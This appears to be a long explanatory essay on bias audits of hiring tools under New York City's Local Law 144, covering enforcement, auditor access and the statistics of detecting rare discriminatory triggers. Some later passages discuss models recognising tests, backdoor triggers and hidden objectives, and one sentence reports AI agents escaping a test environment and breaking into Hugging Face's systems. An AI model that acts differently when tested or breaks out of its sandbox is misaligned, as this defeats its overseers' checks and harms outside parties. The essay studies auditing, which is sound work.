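When the team contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits the search had missed. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still uses them elsewhere.

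So whether a tool has a public audit depends largely on how its user describes the hiring process, which has nothing to do with how likely the tool is to misbehave. Two employers could use the same screener, and only one might publish an audit. If the tool misbehaved only under a condition specific to the other employer, such as a model built on its own lopsided group of current staff, no published number would reflect it.

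Wright and colleagues also had a more reassuring result. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. This is closer to the other study's 53% than it seems, because that figure is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42% of audits with all 23 categories would contain at least one.

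Another 20% of the ratios were missing because the group made up less than 2% of the data. Most of these were for Indigenous groups. A screener that marked down graduates of tribal colleges, for example, would mostly harm applicants in categories whose ratios auditors may leave out.

Employers may also be publishing mainly their favorable audits. The penalty for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so an employer's lawyer might reasonably advise against publishing a bad result. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the study began and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it. Auditors have said in interviews that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. But more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain a ratio below 0.8, so employers don't seem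 to be hiding every unfavorable result. They are probably withholding some, but nobody knows how many.

Employers only have to post a summary, so unpublished audit work could also be better than what is online. An auditor may have given the client results for every job, or tried paired tests, and left all of it out of the public tables. Neither study can rule this out, and neither covers anything after November 2024. Their findings are fairly damning about what the public can learn from mandated audits, but they are much weaker evidence about what the best auditors do in private.

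### What the city checked

The city could in principle learn more than researchers can, because it can question employers. The New York State Comptroller examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

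Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI, the firm whose audits contained the silent duplicates, so they have a stake in the subject, though their summary is still quite critical of the city. They also report that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, apparently the lists that the researchers above had put together.

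DCWP looked only at companies that had already published an audit, so it could find bad audits but not missing ones. Judging by the summaries, both reviews covered only paperwork. An inspector who reads an audit closely might notice random scores or an auditor with a conflict of interest. But nobody seems to have submitted an application to any of the tools, which would be necessary to find a content trigger.

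DCWP also relied mostly on complaints and received few. State auditors tested the city's 311 hotline by calling about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

Better routing would help with employers that ignore the law, but I doubt it would reveal many triggers. A woman whom the career-break screener rejects doesn't know why, and she has no particular reason to suspect the software. Even if she did, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites reports about employers that failed to meet the law's requirements, such as the bias audit, and her employer may have met them all. A different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles discrimination itself.

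DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. By Timko and Schmidt's count, it accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check that audits happen every year, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews, system documents and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

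The demonstrations are the most relevant of these promises. They would let someone from the city see the software running for the first time, and could reveal that an employer is using a different version from the one in its audit. But a demonstration shows only how the tool handles the applications the presenter enters, so the screener will look fine unless one of them is from a woman with a long career break.

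### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has become much more aggressive since then. Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the agency. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the agency's main actions up to early April, none of which was under Local Law 144. The actions include a lawsuit to shut down a food delivery company over alleged wage theft and a settlement of more than $5 million with delivery platforms. The closest to hiring was a judgment against an employment agency for charging job seekers illegal placement fees, with more than $2.2 million in penalties.

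In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still described enforcement of the law as quiet. They warned employers not to take much comfort from this, because enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the comptroller's recommendations.

There are some signs that enforcement might increase. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws when he set out the administration's AI strategy in a speech shortly before the council's October hearing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, reports that more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division have given DCWP greater capacity for complex, data-driven investigations. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and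 advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

No fine against a named employer under Local Law 144 appears to be public so far. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025, and the comptroller found that the few DCWP had taken lacked detail and follow-up. A division that can analyze data could do considerably more, such as asking employers for applicant-level records and calculating the ratios for each job. That would make segment triggers much easier to find, but it would not reveal content triggers unless the records included what applicants had submitted.

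## What auditors are allowed to see

Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit, so the auditor works for the employer. But the vendor usually holds the records the auditor needs, and the law doesn't oblige the vendor to help. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the responsibility falls on employers. Few vendors are likely to be based in New York City, which limits the city's power over them, and employment law tends to focus on decisions that employers make, such as hiring and firing.

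Some vendors commission audits anyway, presumably because it helps sales. Of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found online, five came from vendors.

### Getting hold of the data

Between July 2023 and January 2024, the same researchers interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits, including auditors, lawyers and consultants who prepare companies for audits. Some auditors with published audits didn't accept the invitation to be interviewed, and they may work differently from those who did.

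One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors kept two others from data they needed. Auditors often had to work through a database or an API (a way for one program to request data from another) that released only a limited selection of the data.

Employers could be reluctant too. One interviewee said some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after the initial results pointed to a problem. That might be enough to catch a large, general bias but not a rare trigger, because the initial results will look fine and nobody will ask for more data.

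Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and therefore concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. Another had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split, because the US population is about half male and half female. Randomly labeling applicants to match that split would make the audit as uninformative as the Landed audit, which used random scores.

The auditor who had been aggressive with the vendor also pointed out that the city's guidance contains almost nothing about how to sample data, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, and the study reports no case of it. But when the vendor prepares the file, the auditor may have no way to tell whether the vendor chose rows that would give good results.

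### A ladder of access

How much an auditor could discover depends on what the vendor and employer hand over. The possibilities form a rough ladder:

1. a table of outcomes by group
2. logs that link each application to the tool's output
3. the ability to submit new applications and see what happens
4. the tool's code, instructions and settings
5. the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data

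The table below assumes that each level of access includes the ones before it. In practice, an auditor might get the code but no logs.

| Access | Segment trigger | Content trigger | Test-status trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Outcomes by group** | Only with separate results for each job, employer or period | No | No |
| **2. Logs** | Yes, with enough applicants in the segment | Yes, if enough applicants meet the condition and the auditor thinks to check it | No, because logs show only real use |
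| **3. New applications** | Yes, for any job the auditor tries | Yes, if the auditor guesses the condition | Sometimes, if test results don't match the logs |
| **4. Code, instructions and settings** | Yes, if someone wrote the rule down | Yes, if someone wrote the rule down | Yes, if the code checks for a test or the live version differs from the audited one |
| **5. Weights and training data** | Sometimes, for example if one job's training examples are lopsided | Sometimes, even if the auditor hadn't guessed the condition | Sometimes, but no method is sure to work |

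The calculation New York requires needs only the lowest level of access. The auditor could complete it with the number of people who applied and the number the tool selected in each of 23 categories, plus a count of the applicants whose category is unknown.

Suppose 2,000 women apply to an employer that uses the career-break screener, and 20 of them have had a long break. On the first rung, the auditor sees that 990 women advanced. About 1,000 would have advanced without the rule, so nothing looks wrong.

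On the second rung, the auditor can pick out the 20 women and see that the tool rejected them all. If each had the usual 50% chance, this would happen about once in a million times. But the auditor has to think of sorting applicants by career break, one of hundreds of things a résumé might contain.

The third rung allows a paired test. The auditor submits the résumé of a woman whom the tool advances, then submits it again with a three-year break added. The tool now rejects her, but the same change to a man's résumé makes no difference. The auditor has found the rule with four applications, but again had to suspect it first.

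If a programmer wrote the rule, an auditor on the fourth rung can read it in the code. If the model learned the rule from past decisions, it won't appear in the code, but the training data on the fifth rung might show that recruiters used to reject women with long career breaks. The auditor would then at least know what to test.

Researchers call the third rung black-box access, which means that an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the most advanced AI systems, treats black-box access as the minimum for a serious assessment, two rungs above New York's minimum.

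### Checking the vendor's own test

An auditor might not test the hiring tool at all. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the tool, from indirect verification, in which the company tests its own tool and the auditor checks the evidence. They think direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification can be more efficient when a company has its own audit team.

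The auditing firm BABL AI took the indirect approach in July 2025, when it audited the pymetrics games, which Harver now offers as its Soft Skills Platform. Harver ran the tests, while BABL AI inspected documents, interviewed employees, watched parts of the analysis and looked at "select samples" of the data. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* includes the results. Groves and colleagues consider the law ambiguous about how far an auditor may rely on a vendor's own audit.

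The tool passed, and every impact ratio in the report was above 0.9. The data covered about 475,000 people assessed in 2024. About 331,000 of them (70%) are missing from the table that combines sex and race because the vendor didn't know one or the other.

Employers can also change the score an applicant needs to be recommended, but Harver tested only the default cutoff, the 50th percentile. If an employer raised the cutoff to the 80th percentile for a particular job and few women met it, these results wouldn't reflect that. An ordinary setting can therefore act as a segment trigger even when the model is unchanged.

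BABL AI's report states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free". Yet the vendor tells clients in its introduction to the same document that the audit's findings ensure "that our tools are fair and unbiased".

### A deeper audit of the same product

Five years earlier, a team of academics had seen far more of this product. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a cooperative audit, in which the company opened its systems to outsiders without being legally required to. pymetrics said that every model it deployed satisfied the four-fifths rule, and the auditors tested whether its software enforced this.

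The auditors got pymetrics's source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template. The other seven came from client work, and one of these came with the full data used to build and test the model. Afterwards the auditors watched a pymetrics employee train and deploy a model, to confirm that the company used the process they had examined. They didn't tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run.

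The auditors then tried to get a biased model past the company's checks. They imagined a dishonest client that supplied game results from a very uniform group of employees, or had one employee play the games 50 times and pose as 50 people. Every attempt failed because the software either corrected the bias or couldn't produce a model that passed the checks.

The human steps were a weaker point than the code, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias check and uploading a model anyway. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

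They also noticed that when an applicant skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with a typical value, and that some racial groups had more gaps than others. They tried other ways of filling the gaps, which made no substantial difference to the impact ratios. An auditor with only a table of outcomes could hardly have known to check this.

#### What the audit could have missed

The check that the auditors attacked was an impact ratio, so a model like the career-break screener, with a ratio of 0.99, would pass even if the checking software worked as intended.

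The audit could also have missed a segment trigger. pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects in 2020, and the auditors saw seven, one of which had heavily modified code. pymetrics itself picked five of the seven at random. The auditors explicitly assumed that the company was acting in good faith and that the material was representative.

By agreement, the auditors did not question the four-fifths rule or examine groups that combine sex and race. They also left out the company's yearly checks on deployed models, so the audit provides little evidence about how real applicants fared. Bommasani and colleagues later studied that question using the company's records. The auditors did not investigate the assumption that the games measure something that matters for a job. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that audits of hiring tools should examine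 this kind of assumption.

#### Who paid for it

The vendor, Pymetrics, paid for the audit under a contract with Northeastern University that set the price at $104,465, in three installments. The audit team's final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describes the payments as "up-front", although the last installment was due within 30 days after the project's completion date. The report says the university had all the money before the team delivered its findings.

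pymetrics could review a draft for 30 days and ask the team to remove confidential information, but it couldn't edit the findings or block publication. The public version of the final report leaves out the section on how pymetrics trains its models, at the company's request. Four of the eight authors of the later paper worked for pymetrics, although the paper says that they didn't materially write or change its methods or results.

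Lam and colleagues cite this as an example of an audit without safeguards against conflicts of interest. That seems harsh, because the team published its contract and budget, and the lead auditor promised not to work for a competitor. But a vendor still has a lot of control if it can choose whether to invite auditors and which ones.

### Are outputs enough?

Frida Polli of pymetrics told the technology news site TechTarget that the best way to check an algorithm for bias is to look at its output. Polli compared this to emissions testing, which doesn't require anyone to understand every detail of a car's engine. But emissions testing can miss a test-status trigger, such as the one Volkswagen used when it programmed diesel cars to recognize a test and run more cleanly during it.

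*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors with access to a model's internals can attack it more effectively and interpret it better. It adds that auditors who also see the code, documentation and data can design better-targeted tests.

Later work suggests that the answer depends on what the auditor is looking for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much different kinds of access help. Two of its experiments used small, five-input models trained on artificial data. None of these models was a hiring tool, so the results only suggest what might happen with one.

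In the first experiment, an automated auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average results, which can range from 0 to 1. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 generally reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

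In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made. Full access to the model's internals raised the average score to roughly 0.7 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This access helped because it is harder to fake all the intermediate steps of a calculation than to fake the answer.

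Polli's position therefore holds up fairly well for average bias but less well for rare triggers. If an auditor submits 100 ordinary applications, half from women, and 1% of women have a long career break, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 women has one. Access to the model might help, but so would more applications or a better guess about what to vary.

The case for deeper access is stronger when a vendor deliberately deceives its auditor. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with access to a language model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only submit queries did not. They also suggest that different resources can partly replace each other. A vendor that refuses to release its weights might offer complete logs instead, and for many hiring audits that would probably be a good trade.

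In practice, companies still decide how much outsiders see. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes developers as increasingly secretive about their models and data. Even a serious incident may not change this. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

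### When the vendor doesn't have the model either

pymetrics trained its own models, so it could show auditors everything. Many newer tools are built differently. A small vendor might send each résumé to another company's language model, along with a page of instructions about what makes a good candidate, and pass the resulting score to the employer.

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company in this position typically has grey-box access, meaning it holds the logs, instructions and settings but not the model's weights or training data. The vendor can therefore take an auditor only as far as the fourth rung. To go further, the auditor would have to approach the model's developer, which may never have heard of the employer and has no duty under Local Law 144 to the employer or the auditor.

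If the screener marks down women with career breaks, the vendor's instructions may be the cause, or the language model may have learned to do so before the vendor used it. The auditor can try to tell which by running the same instructions on a different model. An auditor who has the instructions and settings may also be able to rebuild the screener without the vendor's help, as long as the developer still offers the same version of the model.

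The weights of some models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, are public, so auditors could test a hiring tool built on one of them more thoroughly. But the training data may not be public, and auditors can't tell from the weights alone which instructions the vendor gave the model in the past.

### Vendors' reasons for refusing

Vendors have three main reasons to limit access, and each applies to different rungs.

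**Trade secrets** are mostly in the code, settings and weights, which a competitor could use to copy the product. Protecting them is a weak reason to withhold outcomes or logs, which reveal much less about how the tool works. The pymetrics audit offers a workable way to protect the code. The auditors did all their analysis on a cloud-based virtual machine that pymetrics controlled, so the code never left it. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the lead auditor's web page, access also depended on the non-compete agreement. However, a vendor that hosts the machine could in principle watch which tests the auditors run.

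Applicant privacy is a more serious objection to sharing logs. The pymetrics auditors received game results and demographic data without names, and the contract required them to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's completion, so nobody can use their copy to repeat the analysis. Résumés are harder to anonymize, because a list of former employers with dates can identify someone even without a name. A vendor could instead run the auditor's analysis on its own computers and return only totals, but the auditor would have to trust those totals. Paired tests avoid most of the problem because the auditor can use invented applicants.

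Security matters from the third rung upward. Goyal and colleagues point out that even black-box access lets people extract training data or copy a model's abilities. An applicant who could submit unlimited test résumés might also learn how to trick a screener. Limiting queries and giving accounts only to approved auditors would reduce these risks, but a tight query limit would also make rare triggers harder to find.

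An auditor who is refused access can't easily test the tool without permission. Groves and colleagues warn that US anti-hacking law is unclear about which methods of collecting data count as unauthorized, and that automated collection can violate a website's terms of service. The iTutorGroup applicant exposed a rule by applying twice, but an auditor looking for an unknown rule might need to submit thousands of invented applications, which could carry legal risk.

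## What the required statistics can and cannot reveal

Even if an auditor has complete, honest records and makes no mistakes, arithmetic shows that the impact ratio would almost never reveal a rare trigger.

### How an average dilutes a trigger

Suppose a tool selects a share *s* of men, and the same share of women unless they meet some condition. A share *q* of the women meet it, and the tool selects those women at a lower rate, *s′*. The rate for all women is the average of the two rates, weighted by how many women each applies to:

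women's selection rate = (1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *s′*

Dividing by the men's rate, *s*, gives women's impact ratio:

impact ratio = 1 − *q*(1 − *s′*/*s*)

The part in parentheses is the severity of the trigger. It is 0 if women who meet the condition do as well as everyone else, and 1 if the tool rejects them all. The ratio can therefore fall by at most *q*.

| Share of women who meet the condition (*q*) | Ratio if the tool rejects them all | Ratio if it halves their chances |
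|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Even if the tool rejects every woman who meets the condition, the ratio stays at or above 0.8 until *q* passes 20%. For the career-break screener, *s* is 50%, *s′* is 0 and *q* is 1%, so the ratio is 0.99. An employer using this screener could post a higher ratio for women than the 0.979 in the résumé example that DCWP published to explain its rule.

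The formula assumes that the tool otherwise treats men and women alike. If women's ratio would be 0.85 without the trigger, a *q* of about 6% is enough to push it below 0.8. A trigger can also make the tool appear to have become fairer between one audit and the next. Suppose the tool normally advances 55% of women and 50% of men, which gives men a ratio of 0.91. If it now rejects 9% of the women because of a trigger, women's rate drops to about 50% and men's ratio rises to almost 1.

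### How many applicants it would take

Local Law 144 doesn't ask for a significance test, but an auditor could run one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a standard formula for the number of people this takes. For two groups of equal size with selection rates *s₁* and *s₂*, the number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*s₁*(1 − *s₁*) + *s₂*(1 − *s₂*)] / (*s₁* − *s₂*)²

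The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power at 80%, meaning that it will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For the career-break screener, the rates are 50% for men and 49.5% for women:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85.
- The part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.249975, or about 0.5.
- The gap is 0.005, and its square is 0.000025.
- *n* is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.000025, or about 157,000 men and 157,000 women.

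With the 1,390 men and 1,181 women in DCWP's example, the test would come out significant about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no trigger, so running it would be close to pointless. With a sample of that size, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 5.5 percentage points or more, which would require at least 11% of the women to have a long career break.

Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a trigger that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many applicants. A *q* of 10% requires about 1,600 people per group, and a *q* of 0.1% requires nearly 16 million. More selective tools also require larger samples. If the screener advanced only 10% of applicants instead of half, detecting the same 1% trigger would take about 1.4 million people per group.

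A very large vendor might have 157,000 applicants of each sex if it pooled all its clients' records. I doubt the result would help much, because a gap of half a percentage point has many innocent explanations, such as slightly different work experience. The federal four-fifths guideline wouldn't help much either. Its text, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allows a finding of adverse impact when the ratio of selection rates is above 0.8, but only if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". An employer's lawyer could easily argue that a ratio of 0.99 is not practically significant.

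### If the auditor already knows the condition

The auditor needs a far smaller sample if they suspect that career breaks matter and have records of them. They can then compare women who have had a long break with men who have had one. The rates are 0 and 50%, and the same formula gives 7.85 × (0 + 0.25) / 0.25, or about eight people per group.

The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, needs 12 people per group. If the tool rejects all 12 women, the difference is significant as long as at least five of the 12 men advance. If each man has an even chance of advancing, that happens 81% of the time.

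At a *q* of 1%, the auditor would expect to find 12 such women among about 1,200 female applicants. The same holds for men if breaks are equally common among them. The comparison of averages requires 157,000 women, more than a hundred times as many. About 1,570 of them would have a long break, and all of those would be rejected. That would be overwhelming evidence, but the comparison dilutes it by averaging these women's results with those of all the other women.

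A dozen isn't always enough. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate "resolution limits", the group sizes below which no result, however extreme, would count as significant. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for the result to be significant. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because a long run of rejections is unsurprising when nearly everyone is rejected. At a *q* of 1%, it would take about 3,500 female applicants to find 35 with a long break.

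### Triggers that leave the ratio unchanged

More data won't help if the trigger harms every group equally. Suppose the screener rejects everyone with a long career break, and 10% of men and 10% of women have had one. Both selection rates drop from 50% to 45%, and the ratio is still 1. A comparison by sex and race would also miss a screener that rejected anyone who mentioned needing a wheelchair-accessible office, if such applicants were equally common in every group. That would probably be illegal, but the audit doesn't cover disability. Opposite effects in different jobs can also cancel out when an auditor pools the data from those jobs.

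If the condition is more common in one group, part of the effect shows up in the ratio. For example, if 6% of women and 1% of men have had a long break and the tool rejects all of these applicants, women's ratio is 0.94 / 0.99, or 0.95. The ratio reflects the difference between the groups' trigger rates and is a poor measure of how many people the tool harmed in total.

Scoring tools have a separate problem, because the scoring rate ignores how far above the median an applicant scores. If the median is 50 and the screener lowers a woman's score from the 90s to 55 because of a long career break, women's scoring rate doesn't change.

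This can happen with real tools. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) analyzed scores from a recruitment company's ten models for about 77,000 applicants whose sex and ethnicity were known. The company advanced applicants who scored above 50 out of 100. The researchers calculated each model's impact ratios by sex and by ethnicity, both at this cutoff and at the median score. In three of the 20 comparisons, at least one group's ratio fell below 0.8 at the company's cutoff, but none did at the median. The researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells audits, but anyone with the scores could check this kind of result.

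One proposal is to calculate the ratio at every possible cutoff, then report either the average or the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. This would catch a tool that kept women out of the top tenth. It wouldn't solve the problem of rarity, because the ratio at each cutoff falls by only about 0.01 if 1% of women are affected.

### Searching for an unknown condition

An auditor with full records could check every recorded condition, such as career breaks, college or hobbies, but some of these checks will look bad by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 100 harmless conditions produces about five false alarms.

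The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence. Suppose women normally advance half the time. If the auditor checks one condition, the result is significant at the 5% level when six women meet the condition and all are rejected. If the auditor checks 1,000 conditions and divides the 5% threshold by 1,000, it takes 16 women. That is a surprisingly small increase, at least for a trigger that rejects every woman who meets the condition.

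*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of flagged groups that are false alarms instead of trying to avoid false alarms altogether. This seems to suit hiring tools, because an auditor who can submit new applications can follow up each flag with a paired test, so a few false alarms do little harm. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, go further and bound the disparities in a collection of groups all at once, even if the collection is infinite. Their method can also certify that a tool performs adequately for particular groups.

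The bigger obstacle is that conditions can combine. If a résumé contains 200 yes-or-no facts, there are 19,900 pairs of facts and about 1.3 million sets of three. Each added condition also leaves fewer women to test. If each fact is true of 10% of women and the facts are unrelated, any particular set of three is true of only one woman in a thousand. That is two women in a sample of 2,000, and even if both were rejected, that would be too few rejections to be convincing, whatever statistical correction is used.

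Computation also limits what an audit can find. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) recounts a proof by Kearns and colleagues that finding the disadvantaged subgroup is as hard as a learning problem that researchers believe has no efficient general solution. This limit matters for complicated conditions, but a computer can easily check 19,900 pairs, so in most hiring audits the auditor would run out of applicants before computing time.

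Some measures also reintroduce the dilution. Ferrara and colleagues discuss one that multiplies each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population, to avoid overreacting to small groups. If half of all applicants are women, women with a long break make up 0.5% of the population, so their 50-percentage-point gap counts as only 0.25 points.

Deliberately planted triggers can be even harder to detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and Shafer, 2024) cites a proof that no efficient test can find some of them, but shows that it is sometimes possible to neutralize a trigger without finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that someone with full access and enough examples can reconstruct a trigger planted only through mislabeled training data.

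### Trying applications at random

An auditor with no theory about the condition could submit applications at random and hope to run into it. If each has a chance *q* of meeting the condition, the chance that at least one of *n* applications does is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For a *q* of 1%, 300 applications give a 95% chance. For a *q* of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000.

If an auditor has tried *n* applications and nothing has gone wrong, the highest plausible rate of misbehavior is about 3/*n*, which comes from setting the same formula, (1 − *q*)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for *q*. So 3,000 clean results suggest, with 95% confidence, that the tool misbehaves less than once in 1,000 applications. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial,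 including within particular age groups or sexes.

Both calculations assume that the auditor would recognize misbehavior on seeing it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of a drug trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. With hiring tools, this assumption usually fails. If the auditor submits 300 random applications from women, the career-break screener rejects about 150 of them. About three of the applicants have a long break, which triggers the misbehavior, but the auditor can't distinguish their rejections from the others.

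The auditor can solve much of this problem by submitting each résumé twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. The rule's effect is visible when the résumé has a long career break and the man's version advances, which happens in 0.5% of pairs (1% × 50%). With about 600 pairs, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. The auditor has to suspect that the tool's behavior depends on sex, but doesn't have to think of career breaks in advance. After a few of these cases, the auditor can look for what those résumés have in common. This works only if the résumés contain career breaks about as often as real ones do. If the tool gives slightly different answers each time, some pairs would also differ by chance.

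*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), an account of compliance work under Local Law 144, likewise calls the impact ratio alone a "limited and misleading" measure of fairness and recommends such comparisons. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) makes one for every decision by changing characteristics such as sex, race and age to those of the favored group and rescoring the person. In a test on census income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the most suspicious changes found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions by group membership. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the data didn't come from a hiring tool and the definition of "harmed" relies on the same comparison.

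### The case for records of real use

Despite the apparent weaknesses of New York's design, its preference for historical data has an advantage. Even if a tool behaves well only in tests, historical data show how it treated real applicants, because it made those decisions before the auditor asked for the records. With test data, the auditor has to assume that the tool treats made-up applicants like real ones.

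No hiring tool is known to behave differently when it is being tested, but general-purpose language models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study measured only whether models can tell the difference, not whether they then behave differently.

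OpenAI researchers found an even larger difference when they had GPT-5.2 judge transcripts of its own work (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most of these judgments seemed to be based on obvious clues, such as questions written like exam problems. Invented résumés could easily contain similar clues, such as employers that don't exist or the same layout repeated 500 times.

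The OpenAI team's solution was to take real conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified these as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real conversations. An auditor could similarly run last year's real applications through this year's version of a screener. This would also solve the problem that historical data may describe an older version of the tool. The auditor would need the applications themselves, not just a table of outcomes.

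An auditor could also look for a test-status trigger by comparing the tool's decisions on real and invented applications. Suppose a tool advances 50% of women in tests but 35% of equally qualified women in real use. By the sample-size formula, about 170 applications of each kind would be enough to detect this difference. If the tool instead suspended only its career-break rule during tests, the auditor would again have to detect a gap of half a percentage point.

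Using real records doesn't stop a vendor from leaving out inconvenient rows or behaving well during a period that it knows an auditor will examine. Real records can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. A tool that detects tests can't fake real records, but New York's rule largely wastes this advantage because the auditor reduces the records to an average that hides most other triggers.

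### Letting earlier results guide the next test

Random sampling mostly tests ordinary cases. An adaptive audit uses the results so far to choose what to test next, and some recent methods greatly reduce the number of queries needed.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train small stand-in models that match the audited model's answers so far. They look for the most and least biased stand-ins that still fit those answers, then query the audited model on the cases where the two disagree most. To measure the gap between two groups to within 0.02, the method needed 144 queries for a hate speech detector, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. For a commercial model that guessed people's professions from their biographies, which is closer to hiring, it needed 340 instead of 1,748.

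These savings apply to average gaps. The career-break rule changes women's selection rate by 0.005, well inside a margin of 0.02. Ajarra and Basu (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, where disparities affecting a negligible share of people contribute little to their measure. Their method does report where the disparities are largest, and one version still works when the model owner falsifies some answers, as long as each answer is more likely to be honest than not.

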